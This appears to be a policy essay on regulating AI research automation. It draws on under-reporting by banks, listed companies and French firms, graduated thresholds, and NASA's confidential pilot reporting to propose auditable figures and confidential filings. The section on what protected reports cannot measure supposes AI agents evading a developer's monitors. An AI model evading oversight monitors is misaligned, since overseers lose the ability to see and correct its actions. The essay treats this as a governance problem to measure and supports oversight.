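Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied loans in the United States that several banks had made jointly. Each bank filed its own estimate of the same borrower's chance of default, so differences in the borrowers could not explain differences in the estimates. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, a pattern that honest disagreement should not produce. Across a portfolio, the gap between banks reached one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's measured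 capital by up to a third. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found the same behaviour in trading. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or less than once a quarter. On average, banks in the sample exceeded it about 0.6 times a quarter. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its reported figure about 1.3 more times in the following quarter, despite Basel's penalties for poor forecasts. Under-reporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need reliable figures.

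These results are discouraging for AI because supervisors had approved the models before banks used them. Banks' estimates are also easier to test than AI companies' figures, because borrowers eventually default or repay. No event will ever reveal that AI led 35% of a company's research when the company reported 26%. A drafter should expect AI developers to shade their figures once expensive duties are attached to them, though the bank results don't show that developers do so today.

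These studies' methods also suggest checks for AI. A regulator can compare a filing with the figures a company uses to set its own budgets, much as the German study compared risk estimates with interest rates. It can ask several raters to judge the same research tasks. It can also ask for forecasts, such as how much computing power AI agents will use next quarter, and check whether they are repeatedly too low.

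The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms also prevent a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, which determine the capital it needs, below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. An AI regulator could calculate a crude figure from compute and payroll, and limit how far below it a company's own estimate may fall. The crude figure would sometimes be wrong, but the company could not lower it by changing its own estimate.

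### Two figures for the same research

Even a careful self-estimate like Anthropic's 26% involves a lot of judgement. Anthropic published the figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The highest level is full autonomy, which no measured work had reached, and the next is work that AI "leads".

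Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the definition of that level as AI "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or higher, so over 60% was at "AI collaborates", the level just below "AI leads". If a slightly more generous reading of "most of the task" moved a quarter of that work up a level, the share at "AI leads" would rise from 26% to more than 40%.

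An auditor could check this figure by drawing a fresh sample from the same records, asking human experts to rate a few hundred tasks without knowing Claude's answers, and running the evaluation again with a different model. These checks would reveal a biased sample or an erratic rater, but they would not establish the true share, because the raters can all have the same mistaken idea of who led the work.

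How tasks are weighted matters just as much. Suppose that AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, each of which would take a person one hour, and that the other 74 would take five hours each. AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 7% of the work measured in hours. Both figures are accurate, so a rule that requires "the share of research led by AI" without stating the weights lets the developer choose which one to report.

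A rule could require developers to report the share of their research compute spent on autonomous work, counting every agent session that ran for at least an hour without a human message. A developer that used 600,000 chip-hours for research in a quarter, including 90,000 in these sessions, would report 15%. An auditor could check the 600,000 against invoices and the 90,000 against session logs. A developer could still cheat with a script that sends the agent a meaningless message every 59 minutes, but those messages would appear in the same logs.

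OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where a workday is eight hours. This ratio is far easier to check than a rating of who led, but it too depends on definitions. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data miss some agent use. If a third of those people used no agents and the company stopped counting them, the ratio would rise from 3.1 to about 4.7 with no change in anyone's work.

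The compute share does not measure how much of the research AI does, because a more efficient model can do more work with fewer chip-hours, and one very large training run can shrink the share for a whole quarter. The compute share and the company's estimate of AI-led work are most useful side by side. If the share doubled over a year while the estimate stayed at 26%, the regulator would have a specific discrepancy to ask about. There might be a good explanation, such as longer sessions on the same tasks, and the logs would show whether it was true.

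Turning either figure into research acceleration requires another large judgement. Anthropic reported an average productivity gain of four times among staff who used its Mythos Preview model, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough if it means that people do their work five times faster. The same fourfold gain could therefore put Anthropic close to double speed or far from it. In August Anthropic said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

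In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This difference need not mean that Anthropic shaded its figures. METR had extensive access for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Duties that begin at a given rate of acceleration would therefore depend on a number that well-informed people cannot agree on, even when they act in good faith.

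### Research judgement leaves few records

Auditable figures also have a serious weakness, because they record how much computing and typing took place, while a research programme may depend on a few decisions about what to try. An AI recommendation to fund one training run and cancel two others might take a page of text and almost no compute. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in August, and people set the priorities. If agents took over that planning and set the priorities themselves, the compute share would barely change.

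This gap matters because research judgement may be the last bottleneck. Chan and colleagues caution that automating the last task that still needs people could speed up progress dramatically while changing the measures only slightly. Most of their measures also show automation only after it has happened.

Their survey of high-stakes decisions addresses the gap. For each major training run or change in compute allocation, staff would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that managers adopted with little change. The answers are self-estimates, and researchers may not want to admit how little they contributed. A drafter can make the answers easier to audit by requiring the company to save any AI-written recommendation with the sign-off form. An auditor could then count how often the decision matched the recommendation. A high count would be hard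 to dismiss as evidence of AI influence, but a low count wouldn't rule it out, because staff could still consult a model informally before the meeting.

A rule therefore needs both kinds of figure. Expensive duties should depend mainly on auditable figures. Self-estimates can help the regulator decide what to ask, and developers will give more candid ones if little else depends on them. Developers will still try to lower their auditable figures by changing what they do, for example by moving agents to a contractor's computers, but that takes time and money, unlike lowering a self-estimate.

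### Fix the method before the number matters

A rule that asks for a share should first define the total. For compute, the total should be every chip-hour that the company or its contractors use for its work, including idle machines. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer can evade almost any restriction on research inputs by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. Partial coverage can mislead even when nobody is trying to evade a restriction. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. A report on Astra alone would have shown a steep fall in activity when the total had hardly changed.

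Doubtful cases should go into the category that brings more scrutiny. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend this for compute because companies will relabel their work to avoid a restriction. They note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research. A reporting rule could similarly count a research task as AI-led unless the logs show substantial human work, which would give the developer a reason to keep good logs.

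The reporting period should be a whole quarter. Anthropic's compute figures cover 13 to 20 July, which is reasonable for a first voluntary snapshot, but a legal rule should not let a company pick its week. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, so its figures for the following week would have looked very different from those for the week before.

Developers should have to keep the underlying records for several years, even if they calculate nothing from them. For compute, that means the job logs and the rules used to sort them. For a rating such as the 26%, it means the sampled tasks, the instructions to the rater, the exact version of the model and every score. This also weakens the incentive not to measure, because the regulator can calculate the figure from the logs. Developers should also reconcile their filings with their internal budgets and explain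 any large gap.

Methods will have to change as the work does, and each change gives a developer an opportunity to shade its figures. A developer should announce a new method before it knows the result, and report under both the old and new methods for at least four quarters. Replacing the model that does the rating counts as a change of method. Suppose AI-led work was rated at 26% last quarter, and this quarter the old rater would put it at 32% but a stricter new one puts it at 22%. A company that files only the 22% appears to have reduced its automation, even though automation rose six percentage points by the old measure.

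## Let obligations grow by degrees

A cliff-edge threshold tempts the developers just above it most, and duties that grow gradually with the reported figure remove most of that temptation.

Until December 2014, British house buyers paid a single rate of stamp duty on the whole price of a house, and the rate jumped at fixed prices. It rose from 1% to 3% above £250,000, so a buyer who paid one pound over that owed about £5,000 more tax. The government replaced this "slab" system with a "slice" system, as the Office for Budget Responsibility explains in *The impact of the reforms to the taxation of property transactions*. Each higher rate now applies only to the part of the price inside its band, so an extra pound adds only pennies to the tax. In the Commons debate on the reform, an MP said that people had commonly overpriced carpets and curtains to bring the apparent price of a house below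 a threshold (Parallel Parliament, *Stamp Duty Land Tax Debate*, 2014). An AI developer could similarly get below a reporting threshold by moving research tasks into a category that the rule doesn't count.

### The running example on a slope

Suppose the duties in the running example phase in between 40 and 80 on the index, instead of all starting at 50. Each point above 40 adds $10 million to their cost, so the duties cost $200 million for a developer at 60 and the full $400 million for one at 80 or above. The regulator's chance of detecting an understatement is still one percentage point for each index point understated.

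A developer on the slope that understates its index by 3 points saves at most $30 million and runs a 3% risk of the penalty. If it understates by 20 points, it saves at most $200 million and runs a 20% risk. With a $1 billion penalty, the expected cost of any lie is at least as large as the saving, so the truth-telling condition holds for every developer on the slope. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

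*F* = *s* / *d*

where *s* is the cost of duties per index point and *d* is the chance of detection per point understated. Here, $10 million divided by 0.01 gives $1 billion. The drafter doesn't need to know where each developer really stands, because the answer is the same for all of them.

Under the cliff, a $1 billion penalty deters only developers at 89 and above. The table shows the duties developers would carry out in each case, assuming they choose whatever costs them least on average and tell the truth when lying gains them nothing.

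| True index | Owed under the cliff | Carried out under the cliff | Carried out on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | None | None | $50 million |
| 52 | $400 million | None | $120 million |
| 60 | $400 million | None | $200 million |
| 70 | $400 million | None | $300 million |
| 90 | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |

The slope formally requires less than the cliff from a developer at 52, but under the slope that developer would spend $120 million on precautions instead of nothing. The slope also puts duties on developers between 40 and 50, who had none before and will probably object.

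Measurement error weakens this result. Suppose careful auditors can differ by 5 points, so the regulator can never prove an understatement of 5 points or less. Larger understatements carry the same risk as before. A developer at 60 can report 55 and save $50 million without any risk. Almost everyone on the slope can do the same, and a bigger fine would not deter them because the chance of detection is zero. Under the cliff, only developers from 50 to 54 could gain from an undetectable understatement, but each of them would save $400 million.

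If developers were spread evenly along the index, these hidden savings would add up to the same total whether they were $400 million at each of five index points or about $50 million at each of forty. The slope only spreads them across more developers, but that still helps, because a company might risk a scandal for $400 million but not for $50 million. The regulator also loses less information under the slope. A report of 55 means a true index between 55 and 60, and if a developer understates its index by the same 5 points every quarter, its reports still show how fast the index is rising.

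A drafter can shrink the remaining $50 million by measuring more precisely or making the slope gentler. Spreading the same duties over the 80 points from 20 to 100 would halve it to $25 million, but a developer at 80 would then owe only $300 million.

Most laws use steps, because writing forty versions of a duty is impractical. Suppose that four tiers begin at 50, 60, 70 and 80, and each adds $100 million in costs. A developer at 60 that reports 59 saves $100 million at a 1% risk of being caught, so only a $10 billion penalty will deter it. Because each tier is a smaller cliff, that penalty is a quarter of the $40 billion that the single cliff required, but it is still ten times what the slope requires.

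### How companies behave near a threshold

American companies listed on a stock exchange face heavier rules once their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, passes certain thresholds. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) examines three of these thresholds, using floats from annual reports for 1994 to 2018. Companies with a float below $25 million could publish shorter disclosures. Those below $75 million did not need the outside audit of internal controls that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced. From 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million kept a package of exemptions.

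Companies clustered just below each threshold while the rule was in force. They did not cluster there before or afterward, or at values with no rule attached, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the pattern.

These companies mostly reduced their actual float. They paid more money out to shareholders and borrowed to make up the difference, with no detectable cut in investment. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when the float is calculated, but not in the third. Others reclassified their shares. A 2016 study by Gao found that companies facing higher audit costs counted more of their shares as belonging to insiders. An AI developer can similarly idle its agents during the weeks that are measured or change what it calls research.

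Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found a weaker effect at the $75 million line. He estimated how many companies would have been near the line without the rule by counting companies in $1 million bands and fitting a smooth curve to the bands further away. Between 2003 and 2015, 1,272 annual reports gave a float from $66 million to $75 million, 151 more than the curve predicted, or about 12 extra a year. Of those 151, 146 fell between 2003 and 2009, and the excess after that was too small to distinguish from chance.

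Compliance may have become cheaper as auditors gained experience. Companies may also have feared, in the early years, that regulators would add duties above the line. That fear would have been stronger because a company that crossed the line found it very hard to get back below it. An AI rule can address this by letting duties fall as readily as they rise, so that a developer whose index drops from 62 to 57 has only the duties that apply at 57 in the next quarter.

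The two studies disagree about how much the rules cost. Ewens and colleagues infer from the clusters that the median listed company bears compliance costs worth 4.1% of its market value. Dharmapala objects that this inference needs strong assumptions about how companies lower their float. A small cluster may mean that compliance is cheap or that avoidance is expensive. In a Columbia Business School article, Ewens doubts that the costs are high enough to make a company hold its float down indefinitely. This offers little reassurance about AI, because a developer can lower a self-estimated figure at almost no expense.

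French employers similarly take on several labour-law duties at 50 employees, including a works council, through which staff are consulted, and a profit-sharing scheme. Tax returns show far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used the distribution of company sizes to estimate what such laws cost the economy, reasoning that companies were staying small to avoid the duties. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from social security payroll records instead. The spike at 49 disappeared, because many companies had reached 50 employees but reported fewer.

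Honest error cannot explain the pattern of under-reporting. The share of companies that declared fewer employees than their payroll records showed jumped from about 50% to 70% at exactly 50 employees. Companies with 50 real employees were unusually likely to under-declare by one, those with 51 by two, and so on. Under-declaring also helped companies avoid having a works council. The share with a council rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the real workforce did.

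Companies faced no tax penalty for a false headcount on the tax form, but heavy fines for false payroll records. The duties cost a typical company only tens of thousands of euros, according to the longer working paper by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. So even a small jump in obligations leads to widespread under-reporting when lying carries no penalty. The companies that under-reported also grew about as fast as the others, so an AI developer that reports a figure just under a threshold has not necessarily slowed its research to stay below it.

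### What happened when banks got tiers

The experience of American bank regulators is the closest available test of graduated obligations. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put stricter rules on every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the Act's thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly. Congress loosened the rules in 2018, and a year later regulators divided large banks into four categories with graduated obligations.

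| Category | Main duties added |
|---|---|
| $100 billion to $250 billion | A regulator's stress test every two years, which simulates a severe downturn; rules on holding cash and easily sold assets |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | The regulator's test every year; the bank's own tests every other year; tighter cash rules; an additional limit on borrowing |
| Above $700 billion | The bank's own tests every year; stricter cash rules; no option to leave some market losses out of its capital |
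| Banks important to the global system | Extra capital on top of the rest |

The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares bank sizes before and after the change, using quarterly filings from 2016 to 2023. After the change, fewer banks clustered just below $50 billion, and banks grew past that threshold about twice as often. New clusters formed below the new thresholds of $100 billion and, less clearly, $250 billion. Five banks still passed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it.

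The improvement at $50 billion is weak evidence about tiers, because regulators had abolished the duties there. Comparing the two new thresholds is more useful. A bank first faces stress tests and cash rules at $100 billion, and the duties added at $250 billion are mostly of the same kinds. The cluster of banks is larger at $100 billion, where the new kinds of duty begin, but so few banks are near either threshold that this could be partly chance.

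If the pattern holds for AI developers, a drafter should introduce each kind of duty low on the ladder, in a form that is easy to comply with, and expand it later. An outside tester's first visit requires contracts, security clearances and a workspace, but by the tenth visit the developer has little left to arrange except the date.

### Compute, capability and release as triggers

In California and New York, legal duties begin all at once when a training run exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This abrupt threshold is fairly harmless because the duties are mainly paperwork and an auditor can check the size of a training run. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could cut it by a tenth to stay outside the law, but frontier developers need far larger runs to compete.

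A fixed compute threshold also loses its meaning over time. In *Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service report on bank thresholds, Labonte and Perkins (2021) value simple size limits for being objective and transparent but note that inflation gradually lowers them in real terms. For compute thresholds, cheaper chips bring more companies over the line, while better training methods let companies build more capable models below it. A compute threshold is therefore a good way to decide who must file a report, but not how heavy their duties should be.

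Capability thresholds come closer to what a regulator cares about, but they often attach expensive duties to a level that the developer judges for itself. Even well-informed people can disagree about that level, as Anthropic and METR did over the July models, and if all the duties depend on the judgment, a developer will resolve each doubt in its own favour. A rule could instead require an estimate of the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and increase the duties in proportion to it. If the company put the probability at 30% and an outside evaluator at 50%, they would disagree about only a fifth of the duties.

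When a model's release triggers the reporting duty, the developer owes nothing until release and then a full report, and it chooses the release date. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 10 January and releases it on 20 September. Under California's law, the transparency report is due in September, after the company has used the model for eight months to speed up its own research. A report due 30 days after the end of each quarter would reach the regulator by 30 April.

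Release is a bad time for careful reporting because companies rush to get models out, and whoever writes the report has to meet the same deadline. Requiring a burdensome report at release gives a company another reason to keep its best model in-house, where it does the most to accelerate research and outsiders see the least of it.

If reports are due on fixed dates, a developer cannot postpone its reporting duties by postponing a launch. California and New York already require quarterly summaries of internal risk by default, so a drafter could add the capability and automation figures to those filings. Each filing should cover the most capable model the company used at any time in the quarter, released or not. If it covered only the last day of the quarter, the company could avoid reporting that model by switching it off for the day.

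Release should still trigger a short notice, because customers need to know about the model they are about to use. Three months between filings could also be too long if research accelerates sharply. The rule could require monthly filings from developers whose index is above 60. This would make obligations jump at that threshold, but the jump would add little work.

### A ladder for AI research automation

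The ladder below uses the automation index from the running example. It starts with a basic filing, adds outside testing and ends with limits on the research. Each duty keeps growing after the rung where it begins. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Begins at | Duty | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Any level, for developers above the compute and revenue thresholds | File a fixed set of figures each quarter and keep the logs behind them | Monthly filing above 60 |
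| 40 | Admit outside testers to examine the strongest internal model | Two tester-days a quarter per point, reaching 80 days at 80 |
| 50 | Have people review a random sample of the changes that AI agents make to training code | One percentage point per point, reaching 30% at 80 |
| 60 | Spend part of the research compute on safety work | Half a percentage point per point, reaching 10% at 80 |
| 70 | Limit the growth of compute for autonomous research | From at most 50% a quarter at 70 to at most 10% at 80 |

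Each duty starts close to zero and grows gradually, so reporting 59 instead of 60 barely reduces a developer's obligations. This works for tester-days, sample sizes and shares of compute because a drafter can divide them finely. A company either has a safety committee or doesn't, so the duty to appoint one should start at the lowest level and apply to every developer.

A drafter should work out what each rung would cost developers before settling on it. For a developer that spends $6 billion a year on research compute, half a percentage point of that spending is $30 million. The safety rung alone would therefore cost three times as much per index point as the slope in the running example, and deterring the developer from understating its score would take a $3 billion penalty. If the testers who start work at an index score of 40 have by then raised the chance of detection from one percentage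 point to three for each point understated, a $1 billion penalty is enough again. Testing should therefore come before limits.

Developers will estimate what each level of obligation costs them, and a drafter should discount those estimates. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, an early CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their work, Ewens and colleagues put the net costs of disclosure rules 10% to 70% below the figures in earlier studies and surveys. They attribute the difference partly to benefits that surveys leave out and partly to companies' incentive to exaggerate.

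### Firm stops, complexity and delay

Some dangers need a firm stop. If a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, a little more outside testing would not be enough. But a firm stop is a cliff, and it creates the same incentive to under-report as any other cliff. Suppose a developer that reaches 80 must halt all autonomous research until the regulator is satisfied, at a cost of $2 billion. At the original odds, a developer at 80 that reports 79 has a 1% chance of being caught, so deterring the lie would take a $200 billion penalty. If outside testers had an even chance of catching it, a $4 billion penalty would suffice.

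A firm stop should therefore depend on something other than the company's own figure, such as a result from outside testers. The lighter obligations that come before it make this practical, because by the time a company nears the stop, the testers have worked there for several quarters and know its systems. Without those earlier obligations, the stop relies on the company to report honestly when it has the strongest incentive to under-report.

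The gradual approach also assumes that danger grows gradually, but research acceleration could jump when AI takes over the last human task, even if the index barely changes. A drafter who accounts for this will make the slope steeper near the top, which raises *s* and requires better detection there too.

Critics say tiered rules are complicated and that complexity helps the firms being regulated. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own review concluded that its tailored approach to bank rules had impeded supervision by lowering standards, adding complexity and encouraging a less assertive style. The bank had been growing quickly and was still below the $250 billion threshold when it failed. The Fed's report, as quoted by Fortune (2023), said stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more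 resilient. The law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) reads a separate report by the Fed's inspector general as blaming tailoring only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

Steele (2023) argues that tailoring, as the Fed practised it, was fundamentally deregulatory. This is a fair criticism of the bank reforms, which cut requirements for all but the very largest banks when they introduced the tiers. But a drafter can make duties rise gradually without reducing the highest ones. In the running example, a developer at 80 owes $400 million under both designs.

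Complexity does the most damage when it is in the measure. French labour, social security and commercial law defined a workforce differently, and the labour law definition required details of every contract, which neither unions nor staff could obtain. People therefore relied on the number the company had declared. Five thresholds on one well-defined index would be easier to enforce than a single threshold on a measure that only the company can calculate.

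Small steps may also invite delay. A legislature can enact the light duties and postpone the heavy ones, or a company can dispute each duty as it comes due. The remedy for both is to write every duty into the statute at the start and have each take effect when the capability figure reaches its threshold, without a new decision by the regulator.

Grace periods for AI developers should be short. As of 2015, a French company had to set up a works council only after it had reached 50 employees in 12 months out of the previous three years, and it then had another year to comply. A 2019 law delayed some duties, including profit-sharing, until a company had exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. These delays are reasonable for a bakery that takes on extra staff one summer, but at the pace that Anthropic reported for AI-led work in 2026, a developer could pass every threshold before a French-style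 grace period ran out. Duties should follow the latest quarterly figure within weeks. If a rise is temporary, the next quarter's figure will bring them back down.

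## Keep truthful reports apart from penalties

Graduated obligations reduce the cost of a truthful report, but each extra point on the index still costs the developer money. Information-only reporting removes as much of that cost as a law can. American pilots have reported their own mistakes since 1976 under a similar promise that their reports won't be used to punish them, and the history of their system shows which parts of the promise matter most.

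### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge west of Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew discussed how far the controller's clearance allowed them to descend. All 92 people on board died. United Airlines had already told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that such clearances confused some of its crews, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article by AOPA, the American private pilots' association. The FAA had not known what to do with the information.

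In May 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme. The FAA waived discipline for most people who promptly reported an incident and promised not to use their reports against them, but it received no reports in six months. Pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and their union said the FAA could not be the recipient. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone and wanted the data for its research on human error. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, as its then director recounts (Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*).

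The FAA had offered a waiver before NASA was involved, so pilots' silence probably had more to do with who would read the reports than with a lack of protection. The comparison isn't perfect, because the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong immunity when NASA took over. Still, if a rule offers generous protections but has the enforcement agency collect the reports, people may stay silent, as pilots did during the FAA's first six months.

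### How the system protects a reporter

Reynard's account, from the mid-1990s, describes how NASA handled each report:

1. A lawyer read it. Reports of crimes went to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, in both cases with the names still attached.
2. An analyst with experience of flying or air traffic control studied the rest, and sometimes telephoned the reporter with questions.
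3. The analyst detached the strip that carried the reporter's name, and NASA posted it back with a date stamp.
4. The analyst replaced the names of people and companies and any aircraft numbers. Airports in the database often appear as "ZZZ".

After the third step, the reporter could prove they had filed a report, and NASA no longer had a name to give the FAA. AOPA reported in 2018 that ASRS had never revealed a reporter's identity.

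The FAA gives reporters two kinds of protection. Use immunity restricts what the FAA may do with a report. Transactional immunity spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The table follows the terms that Reynard quotes.

| Protection | What the reporter gets | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Use immunity | The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action | Accidents and crimes |
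| Transactional immunity | No fine or licence suspension, though the FAA may still find a violation | Deliberate violations, accidents, crimes and incompetence; anyone with another violation in the previous five years; reports sent more than ten days after the event |

The ten-day limit forces a pilot to report before knowing whether the FAA will open a case. Without it, pilots could wait and report only once an inspector contacted them. The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979. Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have ended the programme, because the public also expected the FAA to enforce its rules. He believes a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity, but that use immunity is essential.

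Use immunity is also the more relevant kind for AI. A capability gain breaks no law, so there is usually no penalty to waive, and developers fear how a regulator will use the figure they report.

Pilots have used the system more and more. ASRS received about 297,000 reports in its first nineteen years, or roughly 15,600 a year, compared with 94,302 in 2017. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* now puts the total at more than two million. Immunity does not explain all of these reports, since AOPA reports that about 42% have nothing to do with an infraction. But people do admit mistakes, and Reynard found human errors in more than 70% of the reports.

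### Denmark made candour compulsory

ASRS is voluntary, which would not suit a rule for a few companies, since all of them could decline to take part. Denmark showed in 2001 that a duty to report can coexist with a promise not to punish. Its parliament required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from penalties for what they reported, and kept the reports confidential. It also made it an offence to fail to report or to breach the confidentiality. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

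The old count must have missed nearly all incidents, since Danish flying did not become sixty times more dangerous. But the new law changed several things at once, so the counts can't be used to separate the effect of the immunity from that of the duty to report. The combination of the two is what matters for AI. A developer would have to file, and would be penalized for filing falsely or not filing, but not for the content of a truthful filing.

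### What protected reports cannot measure

The ASRS database is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. The FAA warns that the reports cover only some of the reportable events, and that people generally should not use them to estimate distributions or trends. A rise in reports may reflect more danger, more flying or more trust in the system. The reports are also largely unverified. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. ASRS analysts may telephone the reporter, but under their mandate they cannot check the account with anyone else.

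An AI version would have the same limits. Suppose a developer reports 10 cases of AI agents evading its monitors in one quarter and 40 in the next. The agents may have evaded monitors more often, or staff may have become more willing to report it. The regulator would learn how agents evade monitors, which is valuable, but couldn't tell which explanation was right. Nobody could calculate the share of research done by AI from such reports either, so that share still has to come from auditable figures.

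### Publication can be a penalty

The US Toxics Release Inventory requires industrial plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so a plant breaks none of its rules by truthfully reporting a large one, but the government publishes the figures with the plant's name.

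*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases fell by almost half in little more than a decade.

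The air may not have improved as much. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reported reductions with readings from the government's own air monitors, which did not always show similar falls. The paper also tested the first digits of the numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural sets of data where about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not.

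This is evidence that the reports were inaccurate, but it doesn't prove that plants lied. Monitors pick up pollution from other sources. The law also lets plants use reasonable estimates instead of measuring, so rounding and crude formulas could distort the digits. But a plant that could choose how to estimate, and whose share price suffered from a high number, had a reason to choose a method that gave a low one.

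Even an AI reporting rule that attached no duties to the figures could therefore distort them if it published each developer's results. Developers might under-report where publicity would hurt them and over-report where investors would welcome a high number. Publishing figures on toxic chemicals had a separate benefit because it pressed companies to pollute less. A government that mainly wants to know how fast AI research is progressing gains less from such pressure, so it loses less by keeping the figures confidential.

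### The scheme from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The most detailed proposal to apply these ideas to AI research is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington. It adapts the quarterly reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator and the rapid notices they file when something important happens.

| Part of the scheme | Terms |
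|---|---|
| Who files | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
| Quarterly filing | Auditable measures of research automation in four categories, with self-estimated figures as a supplement |
| Material-change filing | Due within four business days of discovering a material shift in automation; gives auditable measures of the gain and any safety responses it activated |
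| Who sees the filings | The government, in confidence, with trade secrets exempt from freedom-of-information requests; the public gets summaries in the category of safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report of industry aggregates |
| Checks | Developers keep internal records; the regulator may examine a developer or send an accredited private verifier |
| Penalties | For knowingly false statements and failure to keep the records; none for correcting an error in good faith or for a truthful disclosure alone |

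The main auditable measure is the share of compute used for autonomous work in each category. Estimates such as "researcher-equivalent hours" can only supplement it. The statute would set the broad categories and leave the measurement rules to the regulator, which could update them as research methods change.

Each filing must also describe how far people still supervise the research. It would state what share of the AI's autonomous output a person examined, and apply a four-part test of meaningful oversight. People must be able to intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research, and must actually do so. The volume of work must be low enough for a supervisor to assess each distinct action. The supervisor must have enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe. The review procedures must keep people in material control of the AI's decisions. The share of output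 examined can be checked against logs, but the other answers involve more judgement. A developer could truthfully report that staff examined 20% of the output even if each check lasted ten seconds, so the filing should also include the time spent.

Like the pilots' ten days, the four-day deadline leaves the company little time to see how events turn out before it reports. But the four days begin when the developer discovers the change, so a developer that calculates its figures only at the end of the quarter may not discover a change until then. A drafter can close this gap by requiring an automatic weekly calculation from the compute logs and by stating what counts as material. For example, a filing could be due whenever the compute share rises five percentage points above the last reported figure.

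The promise not to penalise "a truthful disclosure alone" is narrower than it appears. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the regulator use its findings to tighten a developer's reporting duties, help judge whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework, and inform the next round of federal standards. Each round of standards must require at least as large a margin of safety as the last, which invites the ratchet effect. Every framework must also set thresholds, responses and conditions for stopping development for five risks, including automated AI research.

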